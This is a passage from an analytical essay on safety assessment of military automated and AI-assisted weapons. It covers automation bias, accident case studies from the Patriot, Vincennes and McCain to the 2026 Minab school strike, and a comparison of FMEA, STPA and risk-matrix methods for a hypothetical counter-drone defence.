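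A systems analyst would answer that the test leaves out the people who set the conditions. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024), in *Trust equals less death*, interviewed ten people in British defence and security. Those in less senior positions tended to trust automated systems without question, while pilots wanted to keep control themselves. One interviewee, with 23 years in the Air Force, described trust that comes through the chain of command: "I trust something because I'm told to." Ten interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they identify an influence that a survey of volunteers leaves out. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that incentives matter too, because review risks becoming a formality when a force measures success by the speed and scale of its targeting.

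Kahn and colleagues concede that if procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from any individual's bias. Horowitz and Kahn mention the Patriot missile crews of 2003, whose established practice was to default to the automated settings. Yet developers seldom study these organisational conditions. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 civilian projects on the safety of AI and autonomous systems. Only one, on ambulance calls, had applied a method for understanding the wider work system, which includes workload, staffing and skills.

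An army could test this disagreement by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong among the real ones and recording whether reviewers accept them, how long they take, how many cases are waiting and what their superiors have asked for. The engineer already allows for hurried reviewers missing more errors, so the test would need to hold review time and the mix of cases constant while command pressure varies, for instance by comparing a unit that has a daily target quota with one that doesn't. If both units accept about as many planted errors as operators did in the laboratory, the engineer's figure applies in the field. If the unit with the quota accepts twice as many, the figure doesn't apply there, and the army would have to control the quota as well as the classifier.

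Such a trial is feasible but large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accepted errors from 10 to 20 per cent, it would need about 200 planted errors in each unit. At one planted error in every 50 recommendations, each unit would have to review 10,000 recommendations, which would take 56 hours at 20 seconds each or 833 hours at five minutes each. The army would also need a dependable way to stop a planted target before anyone attacked it, so it would be safer to begin with exercises and replays of old cases. Reviewers who know about the planted errors may check more carefully, and then the measured catch rate would hold only for as long as the army kept planting them.

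## What military accidents show about components and interactions

Real accidents involve command pressure that exercises can only imitate. They are rare, and investigators know the outcome before they begin, but accidents can help show whether people die because a part fails or because working parts combine badly. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) re-examines several American military accidents that involved software, using official inquiries, declassified documents and interviews. With its accounts, readers can separate what failed from what worked as specified, and ask what testing each part would have revealed beforehand.

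### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system was involved in three friendly fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile but caused no casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Ding counts these incidents as a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war, although in the second incident the F-16 fired, not the Patriot.

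The loss of the Tornado supports the component view. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that the problem had already appeared in training exercises. A score for that equipment would have revealed the danger before the war. A buyer with a strict limit could then have refused to use the Patriot near friendly aircraft until Raytheon met the limit. Operational tests had also shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars, but nobody corrected this, and the operators' training did not mention it.

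The limit would have had to be very strict. If the equipment had recognised 99 per cent of friendly aircraft and 5,000 friendly flights had passed the batteries, crews would have faced 50 unidentified friendly aircraft, with little time to consider each one. According to the British defence ministry's inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

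The loss of the F/A-18 is a better example of interaction between components. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a "ghost track", the path of a ballistic missile that did not exist. A radar tested alone could have passed, because the fault occurred only with two or more radars. Ding thinks developers would have struggled to discover this problem, whereas operators and pilots knew the identification fault well, and pilots feared flying near Patriot batteries.

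The Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the identification fault. It recommended giving operators more control over firing. But the crews were inexperienced and relied heavily on the system's automated outputs. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have done much better with so little time and such poor information.

### Accurate data aboard the USS Vincennes

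On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could automate much of the work from tracking a target to firing at it. The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data showing the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

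The radar and the altitude reading apparently worked as specified, so scores for those parts would not have revealed a problem. But the display did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. Crew members had to work that out during combat by comparing readings taken at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used earlier naval systems in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. He recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

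A later reconstruction by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer, suggests that the way Aegis numbers tracked objects misled the crew. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, but a nearby American ship had entered it as 4131, and Aegis may have automatically switched the airliner to that number. By the time the crew asked for an update on 4474, the system had reassigned that number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The crew would then have received an accurate report on the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. Ding also mentions a simpler explanation, that somebody mistook the falling distance to the airliner for falling altitude. Both explanations involve how Aegis presented information, and neither requires the radar to have failed.

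The Army's Patriot crews relied too much on a system that identified aircraft badly, while the Navy crew of the Vincennes misread correct data. Giving operators more control, the remedy proposed for the Patriot, would not have helped aboard the Vincennes, because its crew already made the decision and had about four minutes to do so. An alert that a track number had changed might have helped. Experience mattered in both cases, even in the Navy, whose carriers had impressed the high-reliability researchers. One of the ship's tactical officers was uncomfortable with computers and reportedly stuck notes on his screen.

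The Navy's report on the shootdown is 153 pages long. By Ding's count, it refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

### Ding's case against the acquisition process

Ding argues that investigators usually don't look far enough back in a system's history. Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory both concentrate on organisations that already operate a system, but officials and contractors make many of the decisions that affect safety earlier, when they write the requirements. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage.

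Military software has traditionally followed a "waterfall" process, in which contractors finish the requirements before the design, and the design before the code. Because soldiers and sailors don't see the product until near the end, confusing displays can go unnoticed, and developers may never learn how people will use the equipment. Final tests can reveal these problems, but by then changing the design may be too expensive.

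An earlier Patriot failure shows the gap between how developers expected soldiers to use the system and how they used it. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not give it priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer that long without restarting it. A component did fail, but a reliability figure based on shorter runs could have been accurate for those runs without covering the soldiers' longer ones.

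Ding tests his argument with process tracing, following the decisions in each case and comparing them with what rival theories predict. He chose the Vincennes, the 2003 Patriot incidents and a naval collision because other writers had used them to illustrate those theories. Evidence for his explanation would include a fault that people knew about before the accident, that had not made the system more complex and that better training could not have fixed.

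The destroyer USS John S. McCain turned and collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017, and ten sailors died. About an hour before the collision, the captain had put the steering system into a backup mode that let sailors at several stations take control, and the crew became confused about who was controlling which propeller. Sailors had regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. In its report, the Navy blamed the crew and noted that the software had performed flawlessly. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely and that those on the bridge were acutely fatigued. The Navy had modernised the controls without consulting its own human-factors experts. Crews it surveyed after the accident overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

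Ding's fourth case is a success, in which a component failed without causing an accident. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which builds programs through repeated trials with users. The software had trouble as the number of flights grew, and there was an outage. Engineers fixed the software within 12 hours with advice from its users, and the airlift evacuated more than 120,000 people.

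The comparison is suggestive but weak. Kessel Run's program scheduled aircraft, whereas Aegis and the Patriot direct weapons, and Ding acknowledges that its good result covers a single mission. He also thinks continuous updates may be unsuitable for nuclear command. The other three cases ended in accidents, so they can't show how often waterfall projects produce safe equipment. Ding makes a better case about individual decisions than about overall rates. For example, a stricter error limit for the Aegis radar would not have produced the climb indicator, because that depended on someone listening to a person who had used such a display in combat.

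### The strike on the school at Minab

The US strike on Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, is a test case for these ideas in a targeting system that includes AI. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The site had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and the Corps had a naval installation less than 100 yards away.

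Counts of the dead vary. A Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. According to Straight Arrow News, Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, which would make 182. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead in total, so some of the difference may come from confusion over whether 168 includes adults. Airwars, which records victims by name and age, says in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that the strike killed more than 100 schoolchildren.

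The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of the inside detail comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg or CNN, and many other outlets repeat those two accounts. The officials may want to shift blame, and some told Bloomberg they could not share everything they knew. But the officials agree that the target record was out of date.

### How the record stayed wrong

Satellite images show the school becoming separate from the base about a decade before the strike. A fence and a separate entrance had appeared by 2016, according to Straight Arrow News. By 2018 the school had painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games, the Los Angeles Times reports. The school was also easy to find online, and The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes its website.

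In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises Bloomberg's report that the note was stored in a tool with no link to MIDB, the official target database. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the GAO had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

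According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the fence and the playground markings had appeared. Old imagery would then be only part of the explanation, because someone who examined it closely could have seen that the site had changed.

CNN reported on 7 July that the targeting system had warned users about old records (summarised in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets before fixed sites, and some of the intelligence was more than ten years old. Three sources said that senior commanders had approved some strikes despite the warnings. Two of them attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to build target lists and said that the decision had directly contributed to the strike on the school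 in Iran. *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian account of the CNN report, adds that a site with a warning could join the strike list only if a senior officer approved it.

The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that this demand shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff had once spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and checking them against an operation's aims, but with Maven they did much of this in several minutes. If 1 per cent of 1,000 target records omitted a change as serious as the one at Minab, the first day's list would contain ten such sites.

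Several people normally review a target, including intelligence analysts, imagery specialists and lawyers. Suppose five reviewers would each catch half of all wrong targets. If they worked independently, only about 3 per cent would get past all five. But if all five relied on a record that described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that record would be a common cause of failure, and each reviewer could work carefully and still approve the target.

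Staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm were one possible independent check. The Pentagon had expanded this work after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. About 200 people once worked on it, Straight Arrow News reports, citing ProPublica. Hegseth's cuts removed roughly 90 per cent of them and reduced the team at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the Minab strike, from ten people to one.

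The officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times said no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site beforehand, which they attributed to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and nobody knows whether one would have revealed the mistake. The cuts made a wide search much less feasible, because at 30 minutes a site, ten people could check 1,000 sites in about 50 hours each, while one person would need 500.

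Military doctrine also includes optional "target vetting", a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Centcom used it for this site. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told reporters that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A tool that speeds up targeting may therefore have left too few people with the skill to question its results.

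### What people expected Maven to do

Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. The staff expected it to point out stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

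The company's statement and the officials' account can both be true. Software that was never meant to check a record's age has not failed, in Leveson's narrow sense, when it processes an old one, but the staff misunderstood what the software did. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government had primary responsibility for the data, but that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract. Palantir has an obvious interest in this distinction, and outsiders cannot check its claim without the inquiry's evidence.

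The mismatch fits Ding's argument about distance between contractors and users, although Palantir was in close contact with its users. Several former senior officers work for the company, some of them inside Centcom's headquarters, where their job is to keep the software running. Even so, the company and its users apparently had no clear agreement about who would look for old data.

CNN's account also leaves unclear why some staff were relying on Maven to find old records if the targeting system displayed warnings about them. The warnings may have appeared in the database but not in Maven, or commanders may have seen them while more junior staff did not. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Engineers can repair a missing link between two programs, but a commander who sees a warning and overrides it needs a stricter rule or more time.

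Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame for the strike, according to Military Times. They pointed to stale data that people had entered and maintained. This reasonably answers the charge that a classifier misidentified the school, since no published account says that one did. But Maven still belongs in the analysis, because it shortened the work of preparing targets and some staff apparently thought it was also doing part of the checking.

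The table gives the state of each part of the process according to the published accounts.

| Part | What it reportedly did | What a score for the part would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk missiles | Hit the school and its grounds | Accuracy in reaching given coordinates |
| Analyst's tool | Stored the 2019 note | No fault |
| Target database | Described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility | The share of old records, if anyone measured it |
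| Warnings about old records | Marked records that needed review | That the warnings appeared |
| Maven | Processed the record it received | Recognition accuracy, which would not reveal a false record |
| Senior commanders | Approved some sites despite the warnings | Nothing, unless an exercise tested their decisions under pressure |

Only the database record was clearly wrong, and a separate tool already held information that could have corrected it.

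### The inquiry and the changes since

According to Human Rights Watch, the New York Times had reported by 11 March a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the attack. Human Rights Watch said the attack could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake". In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission's report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the administration says it does not target civilians.

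Officials told Bloomberg that the full inquiry had been nearly complete for months. But CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally helps explain such a strike. The inquiry could therefore be nearly finished and still not explain how the record stayed wrong. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to delay publication until after the elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the chamber's armed services committee the report within 30 days of completion. As described, the 30 days would not begin while officials say the investigation is continuing.

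Some practices have already changed. Officials refilled a few of the civilian-harm posts for the Iran campaign, and Centcom held a symposium on civilian harm in October. Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had caught some anomalies.

The new functions address a gap, but their value depends on how many bad records they miss, and the source gave no figure. They could also encourage the reliance that officials criticised. Before the strike, staff wrongly thought Maven would catch old data. Now that it sometimes will, people may check less carefully, as participants did in the studies of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps, which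 would at least add evidence from outside the military record. Nobody looked for the school's website, which would also have been useful evidence.

### Redescribing accidents in hindsight

A reliability engineer could object that Minab was a component failure because the target record failed in its function of describing the site correctly. With enough ingenuity, one can describe the Vincennes accident the same way, by treating the ship's display as a component that failed to show whether an aircraft was climbing. But if every accident can be described as a component failure, accidents can't show that component analysis is inadequate.

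The objection is partly right. Stale data is an ordinary failure mode, and an FMEA for data, of the kind Green suggested, should include it. The targeting system's designers evidently anticipated it, since they built in warnings. A team might score an out-of-date target record 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and, because of the warnings, 2 for detection, giving a risk priority number of 120. If commanders under pressure override the warnings, a detection score of 9 would be more realistic, and the risk priority number would rise to 540. The FMEA would list the right fault in both cases, but choosing between the two scores would require studying how commanders respond to the warnings.

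Systems analysts can use hindsight just as freely. Under STAMP, almost any broken part can count as inadequate control, because somebody could have inspected or replaced it sooner. Neither side should get credit for an explanation that it could have adapted to any outcome. It is fairer to compare the scenarios that each method would have listed before the accident.

For Minab, STPA would start with the commander's decision. One unsafe control action would be approving a strike when the site's use has changed since the last review. The safety analysts would then ask why a commander might do this. Following the feedback channels should lead them to the analyst's tool, which had no connection to the target database. They could also find that a hurried commander might override a warning. The staff's belief that Maven checked for old data would be harder to find, because the contract apparently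 assigned primary responsibility for data to the government. Safety analysts who read the documents without interviewing users could miss it.

In most of these cases, somebody already knew about the weakness. The last column of the table is a judgement about which method would most naturally have included that weakness.

| Accident | What people knew beforehand | Method most likely to list it |
|---|---|---|
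| Dhahran, 1991 | The timing error, for which a correction existed | FMEA, if it covered long periods of use |
| Vincennes, 1988 | An engineer's warning about the altitude display | STPA, through the operator's feedback |
| Tornado, 2003 | Poor identification during exercises | FMEA |
| F/A-18, 2003 | No reported warning about ghost tracks | A joint analysis of several batteries |
| McCain, 2017 | Sailors' trouble with the touch screen | STPA, through the steering commands |
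| Minab, 2026 | The 2019 note and the warnings about old records | FMEA for the old record; STPA for its approval and the missing link |

The table suggests that both methods can find important hazards, but that a better list of hazards would often not have been enough. The Army knew about the Patriot's identification problem, and Centcom's commanders reportedly had warnings about old records. Stricter acceptance limits could have forced the Army to act on the Patriot. At Minab, a rule that kept a flagged site off the strike list until an analyst had examined recent imagery would have been safer than a warning that a senior officer could override. MIL-STD-882E likewise ranks a change in design above a warning.

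Hindsight can still distort this evidence, because people remember warnings that came true and forget the many that did not. A GAO report on Aegis is less open to that criticism because it drew on interviews from September 1987 to March 1988, before the Vincennes shootdown, though it came out three weeks afterward. It described tests held on land, without missile firings, on systems that differed from the fielded ones. According to Ding, crews could also guess the direction and timing of test attacks. But the GAO examined five other systems in the same report, and it identified poor testing without predicting that a crew would shoot down an airliner.

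An armed force could compare the methods more fairly by asking separate teams to analyse a targeting process that is still in use. It would seal each team's list of scenarios and compare it a year later with the errors and near misses that had occurred. The length of each list would also matter, because someone has to decide which scenarios to act on before an accident. If 20 near misses occurred, a team that had anticipated 18 of them in a list of 2,000 scenarios might be less useful than one that had anticipated 12 in a list of 100.

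## Whether system-level analysis can support a decision to field

An official has to decide whether the air base may switch on its counter-drone defence. A reliability engineer can give that official a failure rate to compare with a limit. A team using STPA delivers a list of scenarios and constraints, possibly a very long one, without estimating how likely each scenario is. Reliability engineers object that nobody can accept or refuse a risk on that basis. They also doubt that two teams would produce the same list, that anyone can tell when a list is complete, and that the results justify the time the analysis takes.

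### Scenarios without probabilities

Defenders of STPA reply that for a new system the probabilities are often guesses. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), a thesis written under Leveson at MIT, draws on 23 interviews about how the US defence department manages risk. It concludes that managers whose programmes use experimental parts, for which no failure data exist, would have to make up the estimates. It also cites the Boeing 787's battery. Boeing predicted 10 million flight hours between battery failures, but two batteries caught fire within 52,000 hours, about 385 times the predicted rate.

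The example also supports the case for numerical predictions, because evidence can discredit them. If Boeing's prediction had been right, the chance of two or more failures in 52,000 hours would have been about 1 in 74,000, so two fires were enough to discredit it. No number of fires could have discredited a hazard list that included "the battery catches fire" without giving a probability.

Engineers can estimate a scenario's probability once somebody has found it. For example, an outdated code list at an air base can endanger crewed aircraft that the classifier mislabels. Suppose the airspace office changes the codes every month and the fusion software uses the old list for three days after each change. About a tenth of friendly flights would then take place while the list is out of date. Suppose also that the classifier labels 2 per cent of friendly aircraft as hostile drones, and that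 when both errors coincide, the firing rules lead the operator to approve the shot. The defence would fire at a friendly aircraft on 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 of flights, or about once a year if there are 500 friendly flights a year.

The accidents in the original fault tree have a combined probability of only 0.00126 per flight, so the accident missing from the tree is more likely than all of them together. The engineers had to search for interactions to find the scenario, and they needed the classifier's measured error rate to estimate how much risk it added.

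This estimate was easy because each step has a measurable rate. Engineers would struggle to estimate the chance that a commander overrides a warning during a raid, and the official may have to decide about that scenario without an estimate.

### Whether the list is reproducible or complete

Gregorian and Yoo concede that analysts could keep generating scenarios indefinitely, limited only by their time and creativity. Their STPA of a hypothetical military helicopter produced 67 scenarios from the interactions between the operator and the aircraft's software alone, and they don't claim that the list is complete. A fault tree also depends on its analyst's imagination, but the probability calculated for its top event can make it look complete.

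An armed force could measure how much the results depend on the analyst by giving the same system to two teams that work separately. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios and the other finds 50, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, which suggests that its 50 are about half of all the scenarios and that the total is about 100. Together the teams found 70, leaving about 30 that both missed. This method, which biologists use to count animals, assumes that every scenario is equally easy to find. Engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so the number missed is probably higher.

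Some omissions result from where analysts draw the system boundary. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. By its classification, 29 of them modelled only the system in operation, although a classifier's mistakes may come from its training data. The air base's control structure also omits the people who choose the training images.

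Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that adds data preparation and training to the control diagram and divides a neural network into its layers. They compare it with another team's earlier STPA of an emergency braking system for cars. But they are evaluating their own method, and they mainly compare the control diagrams, reasoning that a fuller diagram may reveal more hazards. A larger diagram also takes longer to analyse and could add scenarios that nobody can act on.

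A finished STPA is therefore better evidence for refusing a system than for approving it. One credible scenario without a safeguard, such as the outdated codes, is reason enough to keep the defence switched off until somebody fixes it. Finding no more such scenarios is weaker evidence that none remain, though it is stronger if a second team has also looked and found none.

### What the analysis costs and what it finds

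The best-known figures on how much work the analysis takes come from Google. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas of a pilot study on the reliability of Google's services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took five months of one person's work, which is a small effort if even one of the incidents was serious.

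The claim about prevention is a judgement about what would have happened, and it assumes that somebody would have found each defect, believed it was important and repaired it in time. Mylius doesn't describe a second team that spent the same five months on an FMEA, so the pilot is evidence that STPA was worth doing but doesn't show that it was better than the alternatives.

Direct comparisons are harder to find. Gregorian and Yoo cite a presentation by Yahia and Fawzy on electric vehicles, in which fault tree analysis and another older method took twice as long as STPA and gave poorer results. Gregorian and Yoo do not report who judged the quality of the results or by what standard. They also say that much research finds STPA at least as effective as the older methods, but they did not test their own proposal against any of those methods. Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, make a stronger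 claim for it.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* is sometimes relevant to this debate, but it records opinions rather than results. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and asked for first impressions. The participants thought both methods would give their work more structure. They noted that FMEA left out how people interact with a model, and they expected STPA to need more training and more cooperation between teams. Several wanted evidence that STPA worked before they would adopt it. None of the participants was an expert in safety engineering, and none carried out either analysis.

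These findings transfer only partly to weapons. An online service runs all day and its owner records every outage, so Google could compare the defects with a history of real incidents. A counter-drone defence may go years without an accident, which would leave little history for comparison. Analysts could also have trouble getting access to developers. In their later work on medical and image-generating systems, Rismani and colleagues chose cases partly because they could work closely with the developers, and for the insulin injector they met two researchers every month for eight months. A contractor that treats its classifier as a trade secret might not allow such close contact.

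The surveyed papers cover cars, ships, drones, robots and a smart television, but the table lists no weapons. Some used variants of STPA that consider deliberate attacks, which any analysis of a weapon would need to do. The closest military evidence is still the Missile Defense Agency's use of STPA in 2005, and its details are secret. It is reasonable to expect STPA to reveal interaction faults in a weapon because it did so there, but there is much less reason to expect that two part-time engineers could do the work in five months.

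### Scoring safeguards in place of probability

A programme that follows MIL-STD-882E needs a rating for each risk, at least to determine which official may accept it. Gregorian and Yoo, serving officers whose research the US Army supported, designed a version of the standard's matrix to produce these ratings. They keep severity on one axis but replace probability on the other with a score for how well the safeguards control each scenario.

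A design change that makes the scenario less likely earns 3 points, a means of detecting the problem and responding to it earns 2, and training or procedures earn 1. A second safeguard of the same type adds no points, so the highest score is 6. Scenarios that the safeguards make impossible go into a separate row. Gregorian and Yoo keep the matrix compatible with the standard by matching each score to one of the standard's probability labels, from Frequent for 0 to Improbable for 6.

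The outdated code list shows how the two rankings can differ. The base could add automatic receipts, which block a code change until every device confirms the new list (3 points). It could also add an alert when the list is old (2 points) and train operators to stop firing when they see it (1 point). Suppose false receipts occur in one code change in 100, and trained operators miss one alert in ten. None of these measures makes a shot less deadly, so the severity stays Catastrophic.

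| Safeguards | Score and label | Rating by score | Probability per flight | Rating by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, Frequent | High | 0.002 | High |
| Alert and training | 3, Occasional | High | 0.0002 | Serious |
| Receipts | 3, Occasional | High | 0.00002 | Serious |
| All three | 6, Improbable | Medium | 0.000002 | Serious |

With all three safeguards in place, the programme manager could accept the risk based on the score, but a more senior executive would have to decide based on the probability. The receipts also score the same as the alert and training, although they leave a tenth as much risk. Points depend on the type of safeguard, so receipts that failed half the time would still earn 3. In the standard's example figures, "improbable" means less than one in a million, and the score provides no evidence for a probability that low.

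Gregorian and Yoo could answer that the probabilities in the table rest on two assumed figures, one in 100 and one in ten, and that a real programme might have invented both. Their score at least rates a better design above another training course, and it doesn't require anyone to invent a figure. They chose a scale of 1, 2 and 3 because they had no evidence of how much more effective one type of safeguard is than another.

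Because of how the method treats severity, adding a safeguard can worsen the official risk rating, and better data would not fix this. Analysts rate how severe the outcome would be with each safeguard, then average the ratings and round towards the worse one. In one of the worked examples, better cockpit alerts alone would score 3 and leave a Negligible severity, which the standard's matrix rates as Low risk. Adding a system that monitors the helicopter's health raises the score to 5. But that system has a severity rating of Marginal, so the average also rounds to Marginal and the risk becomes Medium.

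### Why either matrix can mislead

Sorting risks into categories causes some problems no matter what the categories measure. For example, MIL-STD-882E would class a hazard that would cost $1 million and one that would cost $9 million both as Critical. If the first has a probability of 0.0011, it is Occasional and the risk is Serious. If the second has a probability of 0.0009, it is Remote and the risk is Medium. The expected loss is $1,100 for the first and $8,100 for the second, so an official who worked down the ratings would deal with the smaller risk first. Replacing probability with a score for safeguards would not help, because both losses would still fall in the same severity category.

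The result also depends on how analysts group the hazards. Gregorian and Yoo plotted their helicopter's 67 scenarios individually and found that two remained Catastrophic after mitigation. In one of these, an operator unintentionally engages the attack systems outside the permitted zone. When they grouped the scenarios into 39 broader hazards and plotted those, none remained Catastrophic. Both plots were based on the same aircraft and the same STPA. Gregorian and Yoo consider the grouped version the best way to inform a matrix because it yields concrete safety and cybersecurity requirements, though they acknowledge that it may overgeneralise severity.

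People can also skew the ratings on either axis. Gregorian and Yoo list several biases, including the tendency to mistake an easily imagined scenario for a likely one and to downgrade a risk that would be expensive to fix. Their interviewees described "pencil-whipping", in which staff complete the risk paperwork with no intention of reducing the risk, and briefings meant to please a superior. Gregorian and Yoo expect some users to manipulate the new scores too, so they want separate people to judge the safeguards and the severity.

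Interviewees also said that a matrix helps busy officials find the largest risks quickly. Using one to decide what to discuss first is reasonable, but before accepting a risk, an official should see the scenario, the safeguards, and any estimate behind the rating.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, question whether an official should look for a single level of risk. They studied incidents involving robotaxis and other automated cars. Some robotaxis in San Francisco stopped in the road when they could not handle a situation, which lowered their chance of a crash but could block fire engines. The city's fire department reported 74 cases of interference. A company that counted only crashes would have missed this danger.

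One proposal is to call a system acceptable when a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. One constraint can limit total risk, while others can restrict who bears the risk or forbid particular behaviour. In one hypothetical case, automated driving halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Minimising total deaths would favour automated cars, but a limit on pedestrian deaths would rule them out.

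The air base faces a similar choice when it sets the classifier's threshold. Suppose that over ten years a cautious setting would lead to four deaths on the ground from drones that get through and one pilot killed by the base's own defence. A more aggressive setting would lead to two deaths on the ground and two among the pilots. The aggressive setting has the lower total, four instead of five, but it doubles the risk to pilots. If the government has limited pilot deaths to one in ten years, the base cannot use the aggressive setting. Somebody still has to estimate these figures, so reliability engineers would have as much work as before.

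Koopman and Widen also remove the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. A human driver could be expected to notice when conditions had become unsuitable, but an automated vehicle has to detect this itself and respond acceptably. At the air base, the defence would have to detect that its code list might be out of date and stop recommending shots at aircraft that could be friendly. As with the robotaxis, stopping can also harm people, in this case if a hostile drone is on the way.

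The proposal has no rule for cases where the constraints conflict, and during an attack the base may be unable to meet them all. It also relies on the people affected to say what they will tolerate. Firefighters in San Francisco could complain to the city, but civilians near a battlefield may have nobody to complain to. Koopman and Widen present their definitions as the start of a discussion and do not consider weapons.

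### A combined procedure for the air base

Engineers already combine these methods. In 17 of the 31 papers that Qi and colleagues surveyed, researchers modified STPA or combined it with another technique, in one case fault tree analysis. For the counter-drone defence, a team could use STPA to find scenarios and write constraints, then set a reliability target for each part that enforces a constraint.

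The targets have to come from a limit on harm. If the government limited each pilot's yearly risk to one in 10,000, the base's 60 pilots would bring the allowance to 60 × 0.0001 = 0.006 fatal shots at friendly aircraft a year. The engineers divide this equally between the accidents in the fault tree and the outdated codes, allowing 0.003 for each.

The accidents in the fault tree would happen 0.63 times a year without the interceptor's cut-off, so the cut-off may fail at most once in 210 times. That limit is within the SIL 2 band, but a cut-off that only just qualified for SIL 2 would fail too often. The outdated codes would cause one shot a year without new safeguards. If operators miss one alert in ten, false receipts may occur in at most 3 out of 100 changes, because 1 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003. The table uses the 3/p rule to give the number of failure-free trials needed to support each target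 with 95 per cent confidence.

| Constraint | What enforces it | Highest failure rate | Trials without a failure | Check in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New codes must wait until every device has them | Automatic receipts | 3 in 100 | 100 | Inspect the devices after each change |
| The interceptor must turn away from a valid friendly signal | Cut-off | 1 in 210 | 630 | Send regular test signals |
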